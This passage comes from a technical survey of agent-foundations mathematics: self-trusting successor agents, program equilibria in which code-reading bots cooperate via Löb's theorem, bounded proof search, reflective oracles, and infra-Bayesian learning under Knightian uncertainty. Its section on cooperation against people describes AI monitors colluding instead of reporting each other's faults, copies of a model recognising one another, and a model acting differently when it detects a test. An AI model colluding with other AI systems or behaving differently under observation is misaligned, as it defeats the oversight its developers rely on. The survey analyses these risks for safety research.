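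Such limits matter because an agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, on any day it likes, and each day it waits if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. If it trusts its future self completely, it can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait because it has proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

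Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing certainty with probability in a 2013 paper, *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent language that includes arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his co-authors proved that a language can do something similar with probability. There is a probability distribution P over sentences, including sentences about P, that obeys the following rule for every φ:

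if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The strict inequalities prevent paradox. Take a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign G probability 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.5. The drawback of this probabilistic reflection is that no program can compute P. The proof that P exists uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no practical way to find P.

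Logical inductors, by contrast, are computable, and in the long run they trust their own later prices. But this trust concerns beliefs, whereas the controller needs to determine what its replacement will do.

More recent proposals mostly require less. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying agent would mean that it couldn't change some parts of its code. In 2025 James Payor suggested that an agent could prove that a proof of safety will exist (□*s*), instead of proving safety (*s*) directly. The controller can do this because □*s* follows from the replacement's code. A person who trusts PA can then conclude *s*, though the controller cannot. Few people work on the problem, and Shallow Review lists four papers under tiling agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how an agent that weighs probabilities and doesn't require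 proof should judge a successor.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1. Defecting therefore gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

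The outcome can change if each player submits a program and the programs read each other's source code before they choose. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a **program equilibrium** if neither player can do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 0. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself written in another programming language, or even one with different formatting.

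*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that when FairBot plays FairBot, each finds a proof that the other cooperates. This result is not obvious, because each proof seems to depend on the other being found first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

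1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), from 1.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do. The plant controller could not establish □*s* → *s* because its replacement's proofs do not make valves safe. But finding a proof of cooperation causes a FairBot to cooperate, so step 4 follows from its code.

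Mutual defection would also have been consistent with both programs' rules, but FairBots cooperate because they act on proofs of cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that the reverse rule leads to defection. CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", sounds friendlier than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other if their proof search is large enough. If there is a proof that they defect, they find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

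FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another language, even if the two programs use different proof systems. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

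| Program | Its move against an exact copy | Against a copy in another language | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA for its second check, so it uses PA with the consistency of PA as an extra axiom. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that PA has no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", which amounts to proving that PA is consistent.

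In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch argues that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. If the program were going to defect, FairBot would not have found a proof that it cooperates. This is his reply to the objection that a FairBot should defect at the last moment, since its opponent has already found a proof by then and switching would seemingly gain a point and lose nothing. The player chooses only which program to submit, and any program that defects gets nothing against FairBot.

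### Running the opponent instead

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the result. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is to cooperate with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

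This program is easier to build than FairBot, but DefectBot can exploit it 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. A proof that FairBot cooperates would also show that the simulating program always cooperates, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem, as before.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the idea to games with more players and determines which outcomes such programs can sustain. Without a shared source of random numbers, programs that simulate each other can sustain fewer outcomes than programs that read each other's source code. Levine mentions that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem.

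### Searches that end

FairBot as described could search forever. Critch studied FairBotₖ, which gives up after checking every proof up to a length limit that grows with *k*. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, every one of them either guessed that each copy would reach its limit while still trying to prove that the other cooperates, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

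Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters". Critch's theorem concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*. If a formal system can prove

□_{f(k)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*,

and *f*(*k*) grows fast enough, then there is a threshold beyond which the system proves *p*(*k*) for all *k*. For FairBotₖ, *f*(*k*) is *k* and *p*(*k*) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy".

The proof follows Löb's argument but keeps track of proof length in characters. The self-referential sentence now mentions a shorter limit *g*(*k*), which lies between log *k* and *f*(*k*). Most of the steps are the same for all *k*, so their length doesn't depend on *k*. Adapting them to a particular *k* mainly requires writing *k* down, which takes about log *k* characters. The step that adds the most length is the bounded version of (c), where the system proves that a proof of a given length exists.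 If this step doesn't lengthen proofs too much, the whole proof fits within *f*(*k*) characters for large *k*.

Ten years later, OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking open problems in the mathematics of AI safety for Levine, who was compiling them. The model proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Critch's 2016 version required *f*(*k*) to grow faster than the costs, but his proof uses this inequality as a line inside the formal system. The system must therefore be able to prove the inequality, which is a stronger condition than the inequality being true. Levine calls this stronger condition "internal domination".

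A small example shows that the theorem is false without this condition. Let *p*(*k*) be "no number up to *k* encodes a proof of a contradiction". Let *f*(*k*) be *k* if *p*(*k*) is true and 0 if it is false. If the system is consistent, *f*(*k*) is always *k*, so it grows fast enough. The system can also prove □_{f(k)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, because if *p*(*k*) is false, the limit on proof length is 0, and no proof is that short. The 2016 theorem would then give a proof of *p*(*k*) for all large *k*, and hence a proof that the system is consistent, contradicting Gödel. FairBotₖ avoids the problem because its *f*(*k*) is *k*, and the system can prove that *k* outgrows any fixed power of log *k*.

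Researchers have since checked the cooperation result by computer in the proof language Lean. A 2026 workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and used a proof calculus designed for the purpose. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) then proved the bounded theorem for PA itself plus one axiom about the two possible moves. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Lean checks the proofs, but readers still have to judge whether ten basic definitions capture what the researchers meant.

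Critch had assumed that the work the system needs to verify a proof is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker bound is enough because Löb's argument applies it only to proofs whose length is about a power of log *k*.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. They proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof of this statement would make DIMCID defect, and the statement would then be true because its "if" part would be false. Löb's theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists.

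They also worked out what happens when FairBotₖ meets CUPOD with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

### How long do the proofs have to be?

Duclaux and colleagues' proof shows that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate when *k* is above some threshold, but does not give the threshold. Their degree-16 bound suggests that theory is far from giving a practical number. Even if the bound applied to proofs of only log₂ *k* symbols and all its constants were 1, its value would not drop below *k* until *k* exceeded 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since this is only an upper bound on what one step requires. Still, trying every possible proof in turn would soon become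 impractical.

One of Levine's open problems is how long the shortest proof of *P* might have to be, given a proof of □*P* → *P* that is *k* symbols long. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how much proof search to allow two programs that are supposed to cooperate. Levine suggests starting by running bounded proof searches in a weak system and recording the smallest *k* at which cooperation appears.

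A different rule might need shorter proofs. Payor noticed that if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. The proof needs no self-referential sentence:

1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by ordinary logic.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from 1 by (a) and (b).
3. ⊢ □*x* → *x*, from 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*), from 3 by (a).
5. ⊢ *x*, from 4 and the assumption.

Agents can use this result by taking *x* to be "everyone in the group cooperates" and cooperating whenever they can prove □*x* → *x*. Each agent then needs to prove only that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone will cooperate.

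Some matches are harder because one program has to prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues' CupodTrollBot searches up to *k* symbols for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with FairBotₖ. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove, within *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot's *k*-symbol search fails. If it can, then the proof system can also prove, in about *k* symbols, that no proof shorter than about *k* symbols leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this for proofs of up to *n* symbols takes at least *n*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough.

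PrudentBot has the same problem. Barasz and colleagues proved that two PrudentBots cooperate when they can search without limit, and expected their results to carry over to bounded programs "with the right parameters". Duclaux and colleagues find that when both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit, whether two copies cooperate depends on this open question. A larger limit for the second search might solve the problem.

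### Cooperation against people

Cooperation in these games benefits the players, but not always anyone else. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Reporting then counts as defecting. With the payoffs above, each system gets 2 points if both stay silent and nothing if both report. The company learns about the faults only if one of the systems reports them. Several proposed safety methods depend on one model challenging or monitoring another, including debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

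Levine warns that agents able to read each other's code could collude in ways that people can't match or detect. They might not need Löb's theorem for this. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it rarely cooperates when strangers write the programs. But many deployed AI agents are copies of the same model, and recognising a copy could be enough for them to collude.

Real agents will often have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over its possible opponents. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They measure transparency from 0, where the programs learn nothing about each other, to 1, where each identifies the other exactly. They then simulate populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds become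 more common.

At full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely. As transparency increased, cooperation appeared abruptly at a threshold, which was higher for programs that required more confidence. When programs required 80% confidence and could compare each other's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

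These numbers describe eight simple programs, not language models. They also depend on assuming one answer to the open question about proof length. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and neural networks. They suggest that interpretability tools could one day narrow it by letting agents learn enough about each other's internal workings.

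One of their theorems doesn't depend on the choice of programs. Suppose each player can replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Developers who want AI systems to report on each other therefore have a reason to stop them from verifying each other's behaviour. A model that can recognise a test can likewise change its behaviour without the people checking it noticing.

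In *osgt is weird*, Critch argued that surprises like FairBot's cooperation were a reason to do much more research before building many agents able to read and write code. Such agents are now in everyday use, but the theory still cannot determine whether two copies of a bounded PrudentBot would cooperate.

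## What should an agent believe when the truth is outside its hypotheses?

FairBot can read its opponent's code, but most agents have to learn about the world and each other from observation. Most theorems showing that a Bayesian agent will learn to predict well assume **realizability**, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption rarely holds for real agents, because the world is more complicated than anything they can compute.

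### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff's idealised predictor tries to meet the assumption by listing every source of data that a program can describe. A source ν has weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the predictor gives a string of observations *x* the probability

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^−K(ν) × ν(*x*).

Let μ be the true source. The sum includes the term 2^−K(μ) × μ(*x*), so ξ(*x*) is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

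log₂ [μ(*x*) / ξ(*x*)] ≤ K(μ).

The average of the left-hand side over data from μ is the KL divergence between the truth and the predictor. For a sequence of observations, this equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The predictor's total extra surprise over all its predictions is therefore at most K(μ) bits. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe, a million predictions add at most 100 bits of extra surprise in total, or 0.0001 bits each on average.

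In the coin game, the prior favoured "move right" over "go to the coin" by 1,024 to one. If the agent actually goes to the coin, the first level with the coin on the left gives the predictor a log loss of about ten bits and rules out "move right".

In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called **AIXI**. AIXI gives every computable environment the same kind of weight the predictor uses, updates the weights by Bayes's rule, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Like the predictor, it needs more computation than any computer could do.

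Solomonoff's guarantee covers AIXI's predictions about the results of the actions it takes, but not its choice of actions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that when one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent avoids actions that its prior makes look dangerous, so it never discovers when the danger is imaginary. It may act badly forever even if its hypotheses included the truth from the start.

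### When the truth is not on the list

Running Solomonoff's predictor would require a device that can tell which programs halt, and none of the predictor's own hypotheses describes a world containing such a device. A practical agent's hypotheses must be even easier to compute, because the agent has to run many of them. But its world contains the agent itself, and perhaps larger computers and smarter agents. The agent cannot even have a perfect model of its own behaviour, because it could look up the model's prediction and do the opposite.

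An agent can sometimes make reasonable predictions even when the truth is outside its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers a Bayesian who believes that a coin has some fixed, unknown bias. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the Bayesian's probability of heads approaches 1/2, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the Bayesian keeps making bad predictions however much data it sees. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run, which is twice as long, consists entirely of the other side.

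A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that hypotheses always have to be easy to compute. Suppose a learner must work out whether an unknown function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. But if the learner asks about a network in which every point is connected to every other, the answer is either the total number of points or 1, which shows which function it is. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived. It seems right that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

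### Agents that predict each other

Realizability is especially hard to achieve when several agents learn about each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. They assumed that each player plays optimally given its beliefs, and that those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. They proved that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

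The **grain-of-truth problem** is to find a set of strategies that contains each player's best strategy, given its beliefs about the strategies in the set. Leike and colleagues give a small example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Strategy number *t* cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Against any mixture of these strategies, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This plan is also in the set. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best plan. The set of all computable strategies fails too, because an optimal reply to all of them isn't computable.

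In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this, the **reflective oracle**. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine *T*, given input *x*, output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

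The machines in these questions may consult the oracle themselves, which can create a paradox. For example, a machine could ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed. A logical inductor handles self-referential sentences in a similar way, by settling on a price at which bets for and against them balance.

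To compare two moves, an agent asks the oracle about a machine that plays out the game and outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first move has the higher expected reward. If the moves are equally good, the oracle answers randomly, and the agent chooses its move based on that answer. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The oracle's randomness lets both players choose each side with probability 1/2, as the game requires.

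Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies for a wide range of beliefs about the set. For unknown games, they replaced optimal Bayesian play with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent explore enough for play to approach a Nash equilibrium.

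Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges on the right one, but nobody watching the program can tell how close its latest answer is. Logical induction has the same weakness.

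*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still calls the grain-of-truth problem open. Part of the disagreement is over what a solution may assume. All the agents in Wyeth and colleagues' theorem consult the same oracle. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Vanessa Kosoy called this approach "very fragile" because the agents must be synchronised in advance. The theorem solves the mathematical problem, but it is less help with two AI systems from different companies, which would have no shared oracle.

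These Bayesian agents differ from real ones in another way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) classes them as "decoupled" because they can model themselves but do not treat themselves as part of the environment. The paper offers a variant of the reflective oracle as another solution to the grain-of-truth problem.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

When the truth is outside the hypotheses, learning theorists usually settle for a weaker guarantee. An "agnostic" guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best policy on some list, whatever the environment. Kosoy and Pathak point out that such guarantees are hard to get for agents that act. Even in simple repeated choices, regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies on the list, so the guarantee is useless for a very long list.

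Infra-Bayesianism changes the hypotheses instead. Alex Appel and Kosoy set it out in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes the aim as good behaviour in any environment with some easily computed properties, however complicated the rest of it is. A hypothesis states such a property and leaves everything else open.

Formally, a hypothesis is a **credal set**, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. For one toss of a coin, the set might contain every distribution in which the probability of heads is from 0.3 to 0.45. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, which is reasonable because someone who cannot rule out either of two distributions cannot rule out a mixture of them. The agent doesn't treat any member as more probable than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

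Let C(π) be the distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows when the agent follows policy π, and let U be the agent's utility. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: min { E_P[U] : P in C(π) }.

Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". An agent with several hypotheses gives each a prior weight, works out the worst case within each one, and maximises the weighted average of these worst cases. It is pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it weighs the hypotheses as a Bayesian would.

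Kosoy's standard example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent can represent. The odd-numbered bits may not even be computable.

A Bayesian can fail to learn that the even bits of this sequence are all 0. Suppose she has two hypotheses. Under the first, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 99%. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. Half of the odd bits are actually 1s, so a typical stretch of four bits has one odd bit that is 1 and one that is 0. The first hypothesis gives this stretch a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the second gives it 1/16, or about 0.06. The odds therefore move towards the second hypothesis by a factor of about six every four bits. She ends up certain that the even bits are random, because the only hypothesis with the right rule for them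 has the wrong probability for the odd bits.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis does not need that guess. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the credal set of all distributions that give this statement probability 1. Suppose the agent can bet $1 on each bit at even odds, or pass, and its only other hypothesis is "every even bit is 1". On an odd bit, any definite bet might lose every time, so the agent passes. It can also pass on the first even bit, see which hypothesis is right, and then win $1 on every later even bit. An agent that knew the rule from the start would have won $1 more, so the regret is $1 however long the sequence continues, even though the agent never learns anything about the odd bits.

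The Bayesian could avoid her mistake with a third hypothesis, in which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. But that is still a definite claim about something she doesn't understand, and Gelb shows how another agent could exploit such a claim. Bob thinks that each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions is equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega will ask him one of them. If Bob bets, he gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict the truth as well as Bob's replies, and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so on average he makes

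¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

According to Gelb, Bob can escape only by adopting the strange belief that his answer affects the truth. An infra-Bayesian's credal set includes every way Omega might pick the question. In the worst case, betting loses money and declining costs nothing, so she declines.

### Updating on what did not happen

If an agent updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in it, the agent may abandon a plan that it was right to make.

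Appel and Kosoy's example has two possible environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent cannot assign probabilities to the two environments.

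When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. This part of the plan contributes 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The expected rewards before the toss are then:

| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
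| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent cannot randomise, it should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent applies Bayes's rule and considers only what can still happen, it has no reason to keep to the plan, because either answer might earn 0.

Appel and Kosoy's solution is to remember the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. They replace each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*). The first part, *m*, is a distribution that keeps track of how probable the observations so far have been, and *b* is a number that the agent adds to its expected utility. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes to

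(*m* restricted to L, *b* + expected utility under *m* of the histories outside L),

and the agent then rescales the whole set. After heads, *b* is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, so the agent faces the same comparison as in the table and says "tails". When there is only one distribution, the rule gives the same choices as Bayes's rule. In general, though, what the agent believes after an observation depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in other circumstances. A Bayesian's beliefs depend on neither.

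The framework can also represent predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may also take a second box containing $1,000. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows any prediction, but assigns infinite utility to outcomes in which the prediction is false. A false prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box.

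This trick fails in one version where the boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing that it is full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so the false prediction is never tested.

### Learning against a worst case

A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between "arms" with unknown rewards. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm an unknown credal set of outcomes. On each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome. Let V\* be the best average reward that a player who knew all the credal sets could guarantee. Regret over T rounds is

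T × V\* − the learner's expected total reward.

For a natural class of problems with linear constraints, Kosoy found an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, where √T is the best possible.

Kosoy's result did not limit the learner's computation. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the learner runs in polynomial time and its regret still grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably don't exist.

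The paper first describes a simpler learner. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm with the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and outcome that it has good evidence for. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid for a block of *n* rounds, then averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Because the ellipsoid starts too small, it leaves out some bad outcomes and makes the arms look better than they are, so the learner tries them. The number of enlargements grows only as log *n*, and in blocks without an enlargement the learner loses about 1/√*n* per round. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret over *T* rounds is *n* + *T*/√*n*, which is about *T*^(2/3) when *n* is *T*^(2/3).

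This learner may never discover the whole truth. If the adversary never uses some of its allowed outcomes, those outcomes never enter the ellipsoid, but they also never reduce the learner's reward.

The guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because V\* is what a player could get against a hostile world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for very small problems. In one, the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change on every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid better a thousand times in a row, since an adversary could be using those payments to get it to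 switch.

### The price of pessimism

Aryal and colleagues also measured the downside of this caution. In their "trap" experiment, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian who knew the 99% figure. A Bayesian who wrongly thought only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian who knew the right figure.

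Such an agent assumes the worst only about matters on which its hypotheses place no limits. A hypothesis can limit how often disasters happen, and the agent can learn that this limit holds. This answers the common complaint that the agent should be too cautious to act because nothing logically rules out a disaster in the next second. The agent therefore needs useful hypotheses, and it is unclear whether they would be much easier to find than the full descriptions that a Bayesian needs.

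*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* raises a more disturbing problem for agents that place no limits on what the unobserved parts of the universe contain and that care less and less about each further exact copy of the same experience. Many people share the second attitude because they think running the same simulation of a person twice is not twice as good or bad as running it once. In the worst case, the unobserved parts already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible suffering and no copies of any pleasure. One more instance of suffering then makes almost no difference, while a new pleasure counts in full. The agent therefore acts as if nothing had negative value. In the essay's example, it would create and torture a person so that a child could have an ice cream.

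A reply to the essay points out that this follows only if the hypotheses allow anything at all to be happening somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, makes that assumption for mathematical reasons, but it may not be necessary. Without it, designers would still have to know which possibilities to exclude, and ordinary human preferences about suffering would depend on their excluding the right ones.

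Another commenter observes that expecting the worst makes sense where random changes usually do harm, as they would to a human body or a city. But some situations are already worse than random, such as when a student answers every question wrong on a five-option multiple-choice test and would do better by guessing. The commenter suggests defining zero utility as the level that random disturbance would produce, and assuming that Murphy pushes towards zero instead of towards the worst possible outcome. Nobody has worked out how this would affect the theorems.

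### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI has a form of ignorance built in. Some programs on its list stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, faced this question when they replaced AIXI's reward signal with a general utility function. They did this partly for safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably try to control the signal, even at its creators' expense. A utility function over complete histories doesn't assign a value to a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that when a program stops, anything might happen next. Each way of distributing the missing probability among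 possible futures then gives one member of a credal set. They use the Choquet integral, a kind of average for non-additive probabilities, which equals the lowest expected utility in this set.

The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, the first action always pays 1. The second pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment. Step *t* counts with weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking the first action is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking the second is worth

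Σ 2 × 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ = 2/3,

so the agent should prefer the first. If the end means ignorance, the worst possible future still pays 1 per step, because no reward in this environment is lower. The value of the second action rises to 4/3, and the agent should prefer it. Where rewards can be zero but never negative, the two interpretations always agree, because the worst future pays nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no best policy. If an agent doesn't discount the future and earns 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at time *t*, it always does better by waiting one more step. They rule this out by requiring utility to be continuous, so that events in the very distant future make little difference. They admit that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

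### Hypotheses with agents inside them

Solomonoff's list of hypotheses includes programs that simulate entire universes, some of which might contain intelligent beings. In 2016 Christiano argued that these beings could take control of the predictions.

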